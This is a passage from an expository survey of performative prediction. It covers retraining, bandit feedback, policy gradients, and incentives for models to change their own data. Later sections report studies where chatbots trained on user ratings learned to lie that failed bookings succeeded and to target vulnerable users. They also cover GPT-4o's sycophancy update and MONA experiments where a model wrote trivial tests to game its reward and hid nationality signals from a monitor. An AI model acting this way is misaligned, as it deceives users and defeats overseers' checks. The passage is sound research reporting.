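The last column comes from comparing each model with the one in use. A model θ′ has a loss of 0.1875 + (θ′ − 0.25)² on the samples, and its risk can differ from that loss by at most 0.2|θ′ − 0.25|. If θ′ is more than 0.2 away from 0.25, its lowest possible risk is therefore above 0.1875, the risk of the model in use. The bank can rule out these models, which make up three fifths of the range, without deploying them.

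### An algorithm and its regret

Jagadeesan and colleagues build an algorithm on this bound. The learner works in phases, with an error tolerance that starts at 1 and halves each time. In each phase, it does the following:

1. It places a grid over the models that are still candidates, with every candidate within a distance of tolerance/(L_z ε) of a grid point. Over that distance, the shift can change a model's risk by at most the tolerance.
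2. It deploys one grid point for long enough to estimate every model's loss on the resulting data to within the tolerance.
3. It discards each candidate whose lowest possible risk is clearly above the highest possible risk of the best model.
4. It removes grid points with no candidates left nearby, and deploys another until none remain.

The learner may deploy a model that it has already discarded if the data would help it judge the model's neighbours.

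To measure the cost of this search, Jagadeesan and colleagues use regret, the total amount by which the deployed models' performative risk exceeds the minimum over T rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that regret grows no faster than

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (L_z ε)^(d/(d+2)).

They compare this with the zooming algorithm of Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2008), a standard method for bandits with a continuum of options, which uses only the scores. Its bound is

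T^((d′+1)/(d′+2)) × (L_θ + L_z ε)^(d′/(d′+2)).

The zooming dimensions d and d′ measure how quickly the number of grid points needed to cover the near-optimal models grows as the grid becomes finer. Neither exceeds the number of parameters, and d is never larger than d′.

The difference is greatest when deployment barely changes the data. If ε = 0, the bound for performative feedback falls to √T, so halving the bound on average regret takes four times as many rounds. For the bandit learner with d′ = 10, halving it takes 4,096 times as many. But when ε is above zero and the two dimensions are equal, both bounds eventually grow at the same rate in T. Seeing the samples then reduces only the multiplier, to about a seventh with the coin's constants and ten dimensions. The learner still has to explore, which remains slow in high dimensions.

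The new bound also doesn't require the loss to be smooth in θ or the performative risk to be convex. It does include a term for the richness of the model class, because the same samples must be enough to evaluate every model in the class accurately at once. Jagadeesan and colleagues concede that the ordinary bandit bound may be better for a very rich class.

The algorithm also requires ε in advance, but a bank would rarely know how strongly its applicants will react. In *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2024) add that recalculating the bounds for every remaining model after each deployment takes a lot of computation, and they found that the algorithm had high regret in simulations. They replaced it with a tree search that uses the samples but doesn't require ε or L_z. In their simulations, the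 tree search beat both the 2022 algorithm and general-purpose methods that used only the scores, which supports the claim that the samples are useful.

Knowing the form of the shift helps more. Jagadeesan and colleagues also study location families, in which deploying θ moves every data point by an unknown linear function of θ. The learner can estimate that function by least squares, and regret then grows as √T even when the shift is large. Similarly, because the coin's response was linear, the learner could calculate the optimal model from two deployments.

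### Why logged actions are less informative

A known formula gives the loss for any forecast and outcome, so the bank can score a forecast it never issued. A reinforcement learner usually can't score untried behaviour this way, because in a general MDP nothing connects the reward for one action to the reward for another. For example, the logs of a robot that never recharges give no basis for valuing a policy that recharges.

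However, the size of this advantage depends on the loss, and some performative prediction problems lack it entirely. If the loss does not depend on the model's output, as with 1 − y or the negative return, then L_θ = 0 and the two bounds are identical, so seeing the samples does not narrow the range.

*Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (Chen, Tang et al., 2023) gives an example in which the samples can mislead a careless learner. A distributor sets prices θ, sees the demand z, and wants to maximize revenue. If it sells 100 units at $10 each and assumes demand would stay the same at $20, it will predict a revenue of $2,000 at the higher price. The distributor mainly needs to learn how demand shifts when the price changes.

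### When the lender sees only some repayments

Under performative feedback, the learner sees complete data points. A lender, however, sees every applicant's features but learns about repayment only for the loans it grants. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

Suppose that in the coin example Y = 1 means default, and the bank lends only to the safer half of applicants, those with X = −1. It has deployed θ = 0.25 and wants to evaluate θ = 1/3. The expected loss is 0.194 for the applicants it accepted. For those it rejected, the expected loss could range from 0.028, if all of them would default, to 0.694, if none would. The overall loss on the current data is therefore between 0.111 and 0.444, a range ten times as wide as the uncertainty from the shift.

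*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that ignoring the missing labels can ruin retraining even if applicants don't react to the model. In its example, 90% of applicants have x = −1, 10% have x = +1, and all of them would repay. The model's parameter θ must lie between 0 and some limit B. When θ is positive, the predicted probability of repayment is above one half for x = +1 and below one half for x = −1. On complete data, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives everyone a probability of one half. But a lender that deploys a positive θ and accepts only applicants with a probability of at least one half sees repayments only from the x = +1 group. The best fit to those repayments is θ = B, the allowed value farthest from the correct one. The lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, just as the robot doesn't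 learn what its untried actions would have done.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious form of retraining. The lender uses the actual loss for accepted applicants. For rejected applicants, it assumes only that the probability of repayment lies in some interval, and uses an upper bound on the expected loss. If ordinary retraining with full labels would converge, this method ends up within a bounded distance of the stable model. The bound is tighter when the lender rejects fewer people and when the intervals are narrower.

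The lender can narrow the intervals by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. In simulations based on credit score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the average width fell to about 0.08, and the method stayed closer to the stable model than the alternatives. Adding data from earlier deployments to ordinary retraining made almost no difference. But with a fixed cutoff, the lender can't learn from accepted applicants alone how quickly the chance of repaying changes as applicants become less similar. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate this rate in one experiment by accepting a few applicants at random, which is exploration in the bandit sense.

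*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that a lender sees an outcome only if it approved the loan and the applicant accepted the terms. The applicant's decision may depend on private information, such as an expected job loss. Borrowers can therefore differ from non-borrowers with identical records, so their outcomes may not be a reliable guide to how the non-borrowers would have repaid.

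### Late labels and costly deployments

Jagadeesan and colleagues also assume that the samples arrive before the next round, and they give weekly updates as an example. But a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. If the wait is three years, the bank can test only three models in nine years, unless it deploys new ones before it knows how the recent ones turned out. It sees changes in applicants' features at once, but has to wait to learn whether those changes affect repayment.

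The bank could predict an earlier outcome, such as a missed payment in the first few months, but it would then be optimizing something other than the outcome it cares about. It could also combine its few labelled records with its many unlabelled ones, as *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) does for retraining. This makes the estimates more precise if the labelled cases are representative. The earliest loan outcomes aren't representative, because a borrower can default in the first year but can't finish repaying a long loan until the end.

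Jagadeesan and colleagues also define regret without distinguishing between keeping a model for another week and replacing it, though they acknowledge that replacement usually costs more. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey, describes two ways to schedule updates. Greedy deployment releases a new model after every update, while lazy deployment collects several rounds of data between releases. Lazy deployment suits a bank that has to get each new model approved, but it exposes more people to each imperfect model.

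Chen and colleagues therefore count regret per person instead of per deployment. Their method uses only the losses of deployed models and an estimate of how far apart the resulting distributions are. They prove that total regret grows roughly as N^(5/6), where N is the number of people, if the performative risk is convex in the parameters of the data distribution. At that rate, halving the average excess loss takes 64 times as many people. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention that ruling out bad models without deploying them benefits the people affected.

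### From a sample to a population that also reacts

Institutions often try a model on a small group before releasing it widely. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what the learner can conclude from such a trial when the group reacts to the model and everyone else may react too. In one example, a job centre in Bavaria gives training to the people a model predicts are most likely to stay unemployed. The training helps them find work, which changes the data. The agency then wants to use the model across Germany.

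Rodemann and colleagues prove upper bounds on the gap between a model's loss on the sample and its loss on the population. When only the sample reacts, the bound has the form

gap ≤ L × (A + K × D × c^(1/p)).

Here L is the loss's Lipschitz constant, A is the ordinary sampling error, D is the greatest distance between two data points, and c is the largest share of the sample that changes in any round. The exponent depends on p, which is at least 1 and selects a version of the earth mover's distance. K reflects how reactions accumulate over many rounds of retraining. It stays bounded if the reactions are weak and grows exponentially if they are strong. A larger sample reduces A, but the bound doesn't approach zero unless c also approaches zero.

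They call the result a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. If the job centre trains more people, c rises and the guarantee weakens. When the population reacts too, the worst case is that the sample makes the model's predictions come true while the population makes them false. An example would be drivers in San Francisco behaving as a routing app predicted while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area did the opposite. In a sequence of retrained models, the one fitted before anyone reacted has the best guarantee. The later data still help estimate how many people will react.

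Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bound with German administrative records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them had changed in at least one recorded feature. They conclude with 95% confidence that the gap in logistic loss is at most about 0.3, of which 0.29 comes from these changes. For comparison, predicting a 50% chance of staying unemployed for everyone gives a loss of 0.69.

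The paper's own formula gives a much larger number. With L and D set to √5 and p set to 2, the term for the changes is at least 5 × √(1,816/60,147) = 0.87. The calculation also uses a square root in the sampling term where it should use a fourth root, and correcting this raises that term from 0.02 to 0.2. The total is then above 1, which is too high to be useful. The records also don't include the predictions, so nobody knows how many of the changes were reactions to a model.

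In a second exercise, with 41,585 people, Rodemann and colleagues simulate giving training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers and assume that the training always leads to a job. The bound rises with the share trained, but its term for reactions is already 5.6 at 1%. The exercise shows how the guarantee behaves but gives little evidence of how much worse the predictions would actually get.

The trade-off depends on allowing almost any continuous reaction. If the learner knows the form of the reaction, changing the data can also be informative. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) studies yes-or-no classification under the stronger assumption that shifts are linear. It proves that any class of models learnable from finite samples in the ordinary setting remains learnable under these shifts, so a large enough sample closes the gap.

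## Whether the learner is credited for changing its data

When a bank updates its scoring rule, it can choose the rule that would have done best on last month's applicants, or it can also account for how applicants would respond to the new rule. In the second case, the learning algorithm is credited for changing its data, meaning that each update counts the change as part of the model's effect on the loss. Retraining gives no such credit, but reinforcement learning normally does. The gradient of the performative risk has one term for the model's effect on the loss with the data held fixed and another for its effect through the change in the data, and retraining follows only the first.

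### Two terms in one gradient

Let p(z; θ) be the probability, or density, of the data point z after the deployment of θ. The performative risk is the sum or integral of ℓ(z; θ) p(z; θ) over all z. The parameters θ appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, both terms are averages over data from D(θ):

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)].

All gradients are with respect to θ. The first term is how the loss would change if the data stayed the same. The second term comes from data points becoming more or less common, and it is negative if raising θ makes low-loss points more common.

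The cheaper variant of retraining, which takes one gradient step after each deployment, follows only the first term:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η E[∇ℓ(z; θ_t)],

where η is the step size. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why the shifting data need not throw this procedure off course. At a distance r from the stable model, the shift changes the gradient by at most εβr. On the stable model's own data, strong convexity makes the gradient at least mr long. If εβ/m is below 1, the change is smaller than the gradient itself, so the step points less than 90 degrees away from the correct direction. With suitable step sizes, the procedure converges to the stable model under the same condition as full retraining, though more slowly.

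For the coin, the expected loss of θ′ on data from θ is 1/4 − 2qθ′ + θ′², where q = μ + εθ. Holding q fixed, the slope in θ′ at θ′ = θ is 2θ − 2q, so the first term is 2((1 − ε)θ − μ). Holding θ′ fixed and letting q change at the rate ε gives the second term, −2εθ. The first term is zero at the stable value, μ/(1 − ε), and the sum is zero at the optimal value, μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2:

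| θ | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1/3 (optimal) | 0.133 | −0.133 | 0 |

With a step size of 1/2, following the first term alone gives the rule θ_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.2θ_t, which is the same as full retraining and settles at 0.25. Following both terms gives θ_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.4θ_t, which settles at 1/3.

### Why a policy gradient needs no model of the environment

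Policy gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its value. Let the data point be a trajectory τ and the loss minus its return, −R(τ). The return depends only on the rewards along the trajectory, so the first term of the gradient is zero. The second term, with its sign reversed, is

∇V(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ; θ)].

Ronald Williams published the basic algorithm of this form, REINFORCE, in 1992. It seems to require the probability of every trajectory, which the agent doesn't know. But that probability is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

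log p(τ; θ) = log ρ(s₀) + the sum over k of log π_θ(a_k | s_k) + the sum over k of log P(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k).

In a fixed environment, only the policy's probabilities depend on θ. The other terms have zero gradient, and the agent can calculate the policy's gradient because it knows its own policy. The environment still affects the result by determining which trajectories occur, but the agent only has to experience them.

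Searching brings the can-collecting robot 3 cans and waiting brings 1. If its battery never runs low and it searches with probability θ, its expected reward is 1 + 2θ, which has a slope of 2. The gradient of the log probability is 1/θ for searching and −1/(1 − θ) for waiting. Multiplying each action's reward by its gradient and averaging gives θ × 3/θ − (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ) = 2, which is the same slope. The robot can estimate it by averaging over its own actions.

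The bank's parameters, by contrast, affect the data through people's reactions. In the coin example, the gradient of the log probability that Y = 1 when X = +1 is ε/(1/2 + q). The bank can estimate q from its data, but it can't estimate ε, the strength of the reaction, from one deployment. The same problem arises for a policy gradient if the transition probabilities depend on the policy, because their terms no longer drop out of the gradient.

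The policy gradient is convenient because the agent controls the randomness in its actions. The bank can gain the same convenience by randomizing its deployments, which makes each model an action. Suppose it deploys θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.3 and observes performative risks of 0.194 and 0.184. The slope between them is −0.01/0.1 = −0.1, which matches the table's value for θ = 0.25, and the bank can calculate it without knowing ε. If each person's outcome depends only on that person's features and forecast, the bank can randomize individual forecasts instead and needs only one deployment. Otherwise it has to try whole models, and a model with a thousand parameters has a thousand directions to test.

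### Estimating the population's response

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) proposed an early method for following both terms, called performative gradient descent (PerfGD). The learner has to know the general form of the data distribution, but not how the distribution depends on the model. For example, an applicant's score on some feature might follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread and a mean f(θ) that shifts in an unknown way. The chain rule then splits ∇log p into a known part, the change in log density with the mean, and an unknown part, the derivative of f.

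PerfGD estimates this derivative from past deployments:

1. It starts with several rounds of ordinary gradient-step retraining and estimates the mean after each one.
2. It compares the changes in the mean with the changes in the parameters to estimate the derivative of f.
3. It calculates both gradient terms from the latest sample, takes a step and deploys the new model.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, using only the most recent deployments.

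In the coin example, q takes the place of the mean. Deploying θ = 0 and θ = 0.2 gives an estimated derivative of 0.2, so the second term at θ = 0.2 is −0.08. The response doesn't have to be linear everywhere, because the method needs only the local slope.

If the step size is too small, successive models are so similar that sampling error obscures the difference between their data, and if it is too large, the estimate misses any curvature in how the data respond. For a one-parameter model with normally distributed data and a convex performative risk, Izzo and colleagues prove that PerfGD approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. How close depends on the error in estimating the mean.

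The PerfGD simulations include a distributor that sets prices for five goods, where demand for each good falls as its price rises. Full retraining kept every price at the permitted maximum because it treats demand as fixed. PerfGD found the prices with the highest revenue. Compared with gradient-step retraining, PerfGD reduced the performative risk by about 9% in a simulated spam filter and by more than a factor of ten in a regression problem. These tests favour PerfGD because the simulated populations reacted in the way it assumes.

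The method also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so in this form it can't be used for large neural networks. If the assumed distribution is wrong, more data won't remove the resulting error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Lin and Zrnic showing that when data are scarce, a simple but wrong model of the response can outperform a search that uses no model, because its sampling error shrinks much faster. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), Izzo and colleagues adapted the method to populations that react gradually.

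### Learning and steering

For a small change in the model, the two gradient terms correspond to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split between learning and steering. The first term gives the effect of learning from the current data, and the second gives the effect of steering the data to be easier to predict.

The effect of a larger change on the loss splits in the same way. Moving the coin's model from the stable value of 0.25 to the optimal value of 1/3 raises the loss on the current data by 0.0069, but the resulting shift in the data then lowers the loss by 0.0111.

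How much a firm can gain by steering people depends on its power over them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, which is how far, on average, a firm could move its participants' data by taking the available action that moves the data most. If a firm ignores steering and fits the best model to its current data, then under suitable conditions on the loss, the model's performative risk exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times the firm's performative power. A navigation service with few users can do little more than predict traffic, whereas one with millions can redirect it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this difference to the economic distinction between a firm that has to accept the market price and one that can set it.

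Steering can be good or bad for the people involved. A collision-warning system is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts, so it makes its own predictions false when it works. A news service could make clicks easier to predict by narrowing its readers' interests or by driving away readers with unusual tastes, and the same second term would reward either. Reinforcement learning gives credit for such effects by design, so using it on a prediction problem means deciding whether the system should get credit for changing people.

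### Experiments on hidden incentives

A designer who doesn't want a predictor to steer people could leave out the second term and train on each batch of data as if it were fixed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether that is enough in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, and hidden if the learner still wouldn't learn that behaviour with plenty of capacity and training. They worried that a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure could reveal a hidden incentive.

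In the first test, the learner has to guess two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes all uncertainty about the first number in the next. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't credit a guess for its effect on the next round, and it learned to guess zero.

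The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating costs 1/2 in the current round and adds 1 to the reward in the next:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent with a discount factor of zero should always defect, because it gets no credit for the next round. Agents trained with REINFORCE defected almost every time.

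Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. It regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With this outer loop, the learners often made the bad guess in the first test and cooperated in the second. The reward function and the learners' own updates were the same as before, but selection favoured learners that had created good conditions for themselves. The effect was strongest with large populations and frequent copying.

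The agents cooperated even when the method copied agents after every round, so that selection considered only the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with a population of five cooperators. If one starts to defect, it earns the most in that round, and the method copies it over a second agent. In the next round, the first defector earns the least, so the method overwrites it instead of a cooperator, which keeps defection from spreading.

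An agent's own habits can create a similar correlation without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and here the agent could not see its previous action. When the agent mostly repeats itself, cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection usually follows defection and earns −1/2. Averaging these rewards can make the agent rate cooperation too highly. In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent ended up cooperating most of the time, despite a discount factor of zero. These runs started from a specially chosen initial memory and state, and without that starting point the agent always learned to defect.

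The third experiment was a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in that type of article, and users whose interests matched the recommendations came back more often. Krueger and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with 20 recommenders, both with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the user base change faster and users' interests change faster and by more overall. At equal levels of accuracy, selection increased these changes only for recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time.

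They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's action benefits another. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the first two tests, although ten learners with copying after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't noticeably reduce the changes in the news simulation. The copies of the environment had become different, so a recommender suited to one audience no longer suited the next.

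Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of influence into each of these small, artificial environments. Their results show that a short-sighted update rule is not enough to prevent such influence if another part of the process selects for long-term results. A company that runs several models and keeps the one with the best user figures is selecting in this way, even if each model trains only on past data.

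### Models trained on their users' ratings

In the prisoner's dilemma test, the agent got credit for its effect on the current reward, as any reinforcement learner does, but not for its effect on the next round. A chatbot trained on ratings therefore gets credit for whatever makes a user approve of its reply, even with a discount factor of zero.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this by repeatedly training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot to make a booking, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, and the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage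 them after only a few rounds of training, although it had started as a safety-trained model.

In a further test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and behaved well with almost everyone else. This made the harm hard to detect in general tests, and scores on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity barely changed. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but began persuading users not to book.

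The conversations lasted only one or two steps, so this behaviour didn't depend on credit for distant effects. Training over as many as ten steps did not make it much worse, and Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Language models played the users, and some of their reactions were unrealistic, so the experiments don't show how often real users would reward such behaviour.

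A milder version occurred in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the product's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among several other changes. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Because several things changed at once, the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But the trial had the same weakness as the ratings, because both relied on what users liked at the time.

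*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how a team repeatedly improved chat models already in use, reports similar problems. The team trained models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with the team's main reward model on which chat models were better, but they were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so the thumbs-up predictor gave higher scores to flattery. Users also tend to rate the final answer rather than a clarifying question, so it gave higher scores to long answers than to questions. The team now uses the predictions only as additional scores for ranking several candidate replies. This weakens the pressure on the model but doesn't remove it, because a reply with a high predicted score is still more likely to be chosen.

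### Withholding credit for later effects

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed credit for later effects. Each action earns an immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The learner maximizes only this sum, as if the discount factor were zero. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer considers sensible in advance.

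The paper formalizes this claim. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could do better by controlling that quantity directly. An ordinary reinforcement learner has such incentives over all later states and rewards. An agent trained with MONA has them over the current state, reward and approval score, but not over anything later.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the reward for passing them easy to earn. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the rewards were the same, but the model's test-writing was not credited for the reward its code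 later earned. The model earned less measured reward and wrote better code.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then make each decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, and used this hidden signal in its decisions. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The model trained with MONA achieved about the best score possible without nationality, and its decisions barely changed when the researchers altered the nationality on the form.

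The result depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcomes of decisions made by a separate, frozen copy of the model, the hidden signal returned. The rewriting model had learned to influence the frozen copy because the approval score credited it for the results. The score therefore has to be based on how good an action seems beforehand rather than on its outcome.

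MONA also doesn't prevent undesirable behaviour that is rewarded within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example, so their method would not have prevented much of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues observed. It can also reduce performance, because the learner has no incentive to adopt a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. Krueger and colleagues' findings suggest that if developers train many models with MONA but keep the one with the best long-term results, this selection could restore the credit that the training withheld.

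### Influence without credit

A predictor can greatly influence its data even if it gets no credit for doing so. In the coin example, retraining from θ = 0 to the stable model widens the gap between the two groups' actual frequencies from 40 to 50 percentage points, although no update takes this effect into account.

Suppose the reaction is stronger, so that publishing a forecast ŷ makes an event happen with probability 3ŷ² − 2ŷ³. Forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 each equal the probability they produce. Retraining from a forecast of 0.6 gives 0.648, then 0.716, and eventually approaches 1, while retraining from 0.4 approaches 0. The first forecast therefore determines whether the event ends up always or never happening, even though each later forecast only copies the frequency just observed. Both end points also have the lowest possible squared error, so a learner fully credited for changing its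 data could have ended up at the same place. We can't tell from the final forecast alone how the learner was trained, which is why Krueger and colleagues had to compare recommenders with and without selection.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how a similar loop could affect competing chatbots. In an earlier experiment with human participants, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each company trains its model on its own users' feedback, the models could diverge politically, which would sort their users further.

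To test the training step, Törnberg and colleagues trained one of each pair of identical models on simulated feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other on simulated feedback from 90% Republicans. They then asked both models 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ strongly. The paired models gave different answers to 12% of the questions for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of these differences could be due to chance in training, because the study had no comparison pairs trained on the same feedback. But in all five runs for each kind of model, the models differed on average in the expected political direction. The 90% audiences were a deliberate stress test, and lighter training reduced the disagreement to 3–4% in the two models tested.

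Törnberg and colleagues then simulated the whole loop. Small initial differences between the models attracted different audiences, whose feedback pushed the models further apart. The training fitted each model to the users it already had and gave it no credit for attracting more users of the same kind. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, replacing each audience's feedback with feedback from the general population cut the disagreement from 32% to 4%. Pooling feedback in this way changes whose data the model learns from, so it can limit the drift even though the drift doesn't come from credit for influence.

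A designer could remove a model's incentive to change its users, or go further and penalize it for changing them at all. Krueger and colleagues distinguish the two and often prefer only removing the incentive. A recommender with an incentive to keep people's preferences fixed would also have an incentive to hide a good argument that might change someone's mind.

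## Performative prediction as causal inference

A designer may want to reward, ignore or penalize a model's influence on people. In each case, measuring that influence is a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Its central distinction is between observing something and bringing it about.

### Observing and intervening

Suppose that half of a bank's applicants have secure jobs. At a low interest rate, 10% of the secure applicants and 30% of the others default. A high interest rate raises both figures by 10 percentage points. The bank charges the high rate to 20% of the secure applicants and 80% of the others. In its records, 36% of the people charged the high rate defaulted, compared with 14% of those charged the low rate. This gap of 22 points is more than twice the true effect, because the people charged the high rate were also less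 likely to have secure jobs.

The do-operator distinguishes setting the rate from observing it. P(default | high rate) is the frequency of default among people who got the high rate, 36%. P(default | do(high rate)) is the frequency if the bank charged everyone the high rate, which is 30%, the average of 20% and 40%. With do(low rate) it is 20%, so the true effect is 10 points. Formally, a causal model has an equation for each variable, and an intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives a medical example. Patients on two treatments differ in some background factor, but an intervention fixes the treatment without changing the population's mix of that factor.

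Perdomo and colleagues interpret the distribution map D(θ) as the distribution of the data after an intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ. This interpretation relies on the basic framework's assumption that the same model always produces the same distribution.

This assumption matters whenever the bank compares deployments. In the coin example, suppose the bank deploys θ = 0 in a good year and observes q = 0.20. It then deploys θ = 0.2 in a recession. The recession widens the gap between safe and risky applicants, so the bank observes 0.26 instead of 0.24. It would then estimate the feedback strength as 0.3 instead of 0.2, and place the optimal model at 0.5 instead of 1/3. The assumption also fails if people remember earlier models, even in a steady economy.

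### Whether retraining avoids causal questions

To find a performatively optimal model, the bank has to know D(θ) for models it has not deployed, which requires a causal estimate. To retrain, it needs only D(θ_t), and it already has a sample from that distribution because θ_t is the model in use. Deploying each retrained model is an intervention, but the bank does not have to predict its effect beforehand. Perdomo and colleagues therefore contrast their interest in stable models with causal inference, which estimates the effects of interventions.

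Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculate the extra error that results from ignoring performativity. Suppose a learner fits a predictor to data from one deployed model, and someone then deploys a different model. If predictions shift outcomes linearly with strength α, the predictor's expected squared error rises by α² times the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. When retraining reaches a stable model, the old and new models make the same predictions, so this extra error disappears.

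But the bank faces a causal question if it wants to know in advance whether retraining will converge. The convergence theorem depends on the sensitivity ε, which bounds how much intervening on the model changes the data. Without knowing ε, the bank can only retrain and see what happens.

Causal questions also arise when the bank asks whether a stable model is good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It then examines whether such predictors are valuable. If the event is a default, and forecasts of 0 and 1 would both come true, accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer the forecast of 0, under which everyone repays.

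An alarm system makes the problem worse. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates a model that warns of a bad outcome, such as a patient's death, with staff stepping in whenever the predicted risk exceeds one half. The system reduces the share of cases that end badly from half to about 1 in 33. (The risk formula printed in the paper would give about 1 in 5, so the simulation seems to have used a steeper curve.) The people who triggered alarms now do well, so a model retrained on the new data rates them as safe, the alarms stop, and the bad outcomes return.

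Retraining once more would restore the first model, and the cycle would repeat. No stable model exists, because a high forecast prevents the outcome and a low one allows it. The hospital needs to know what each patient's risk would be if nobody raised an alarm. Boeken and colleagues call this causal quantity the baseline predictor, and ordinary retraining doesn't estimate it. Retraining therefore avoids causal questions only if the sole goal is accuracy on the data that results from using the model.

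### Why logged predictions hide their own effect

A bank might hope to learn the effect of its predictions by recording them and comparing them with what happened. Let x measure an applicant's debts, and let ŷ be the amount the bank predicts the applicant will fail to repay. Suppose the actual amount is y = x + 0.5ŷ, because a higher prediction leads to a higher interest rate. If the bank's model is ŷ = 2x, then y = x + 0.5 × 2x = 2x, so every prediction comes true and the model is stable.

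The bank's records fit at least three explanations, which disagree about what would happen under a more lenient model, ŷ = x:

| Explanation | Outcome under ŷ = 2x | Outcome under ŷ = x |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions have no effect: y = 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Predictions have some effect: y = x + 0.5ŷ | 2x | 1.5x |
| Only the prediction matters: y = ŷ | 2x | x |

More records of the same kind wouldn't help, since everyone with the same debts gets the same prediction. In statistical terms, the effect is not identifiable, meaning that causal models that agree on all the data the bank could collect imply different effects. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, this happens whenever the deployed model is a deterministic function of the features and predictions have some effect. They compare the problem to a regression on two perfectly correlated variables.

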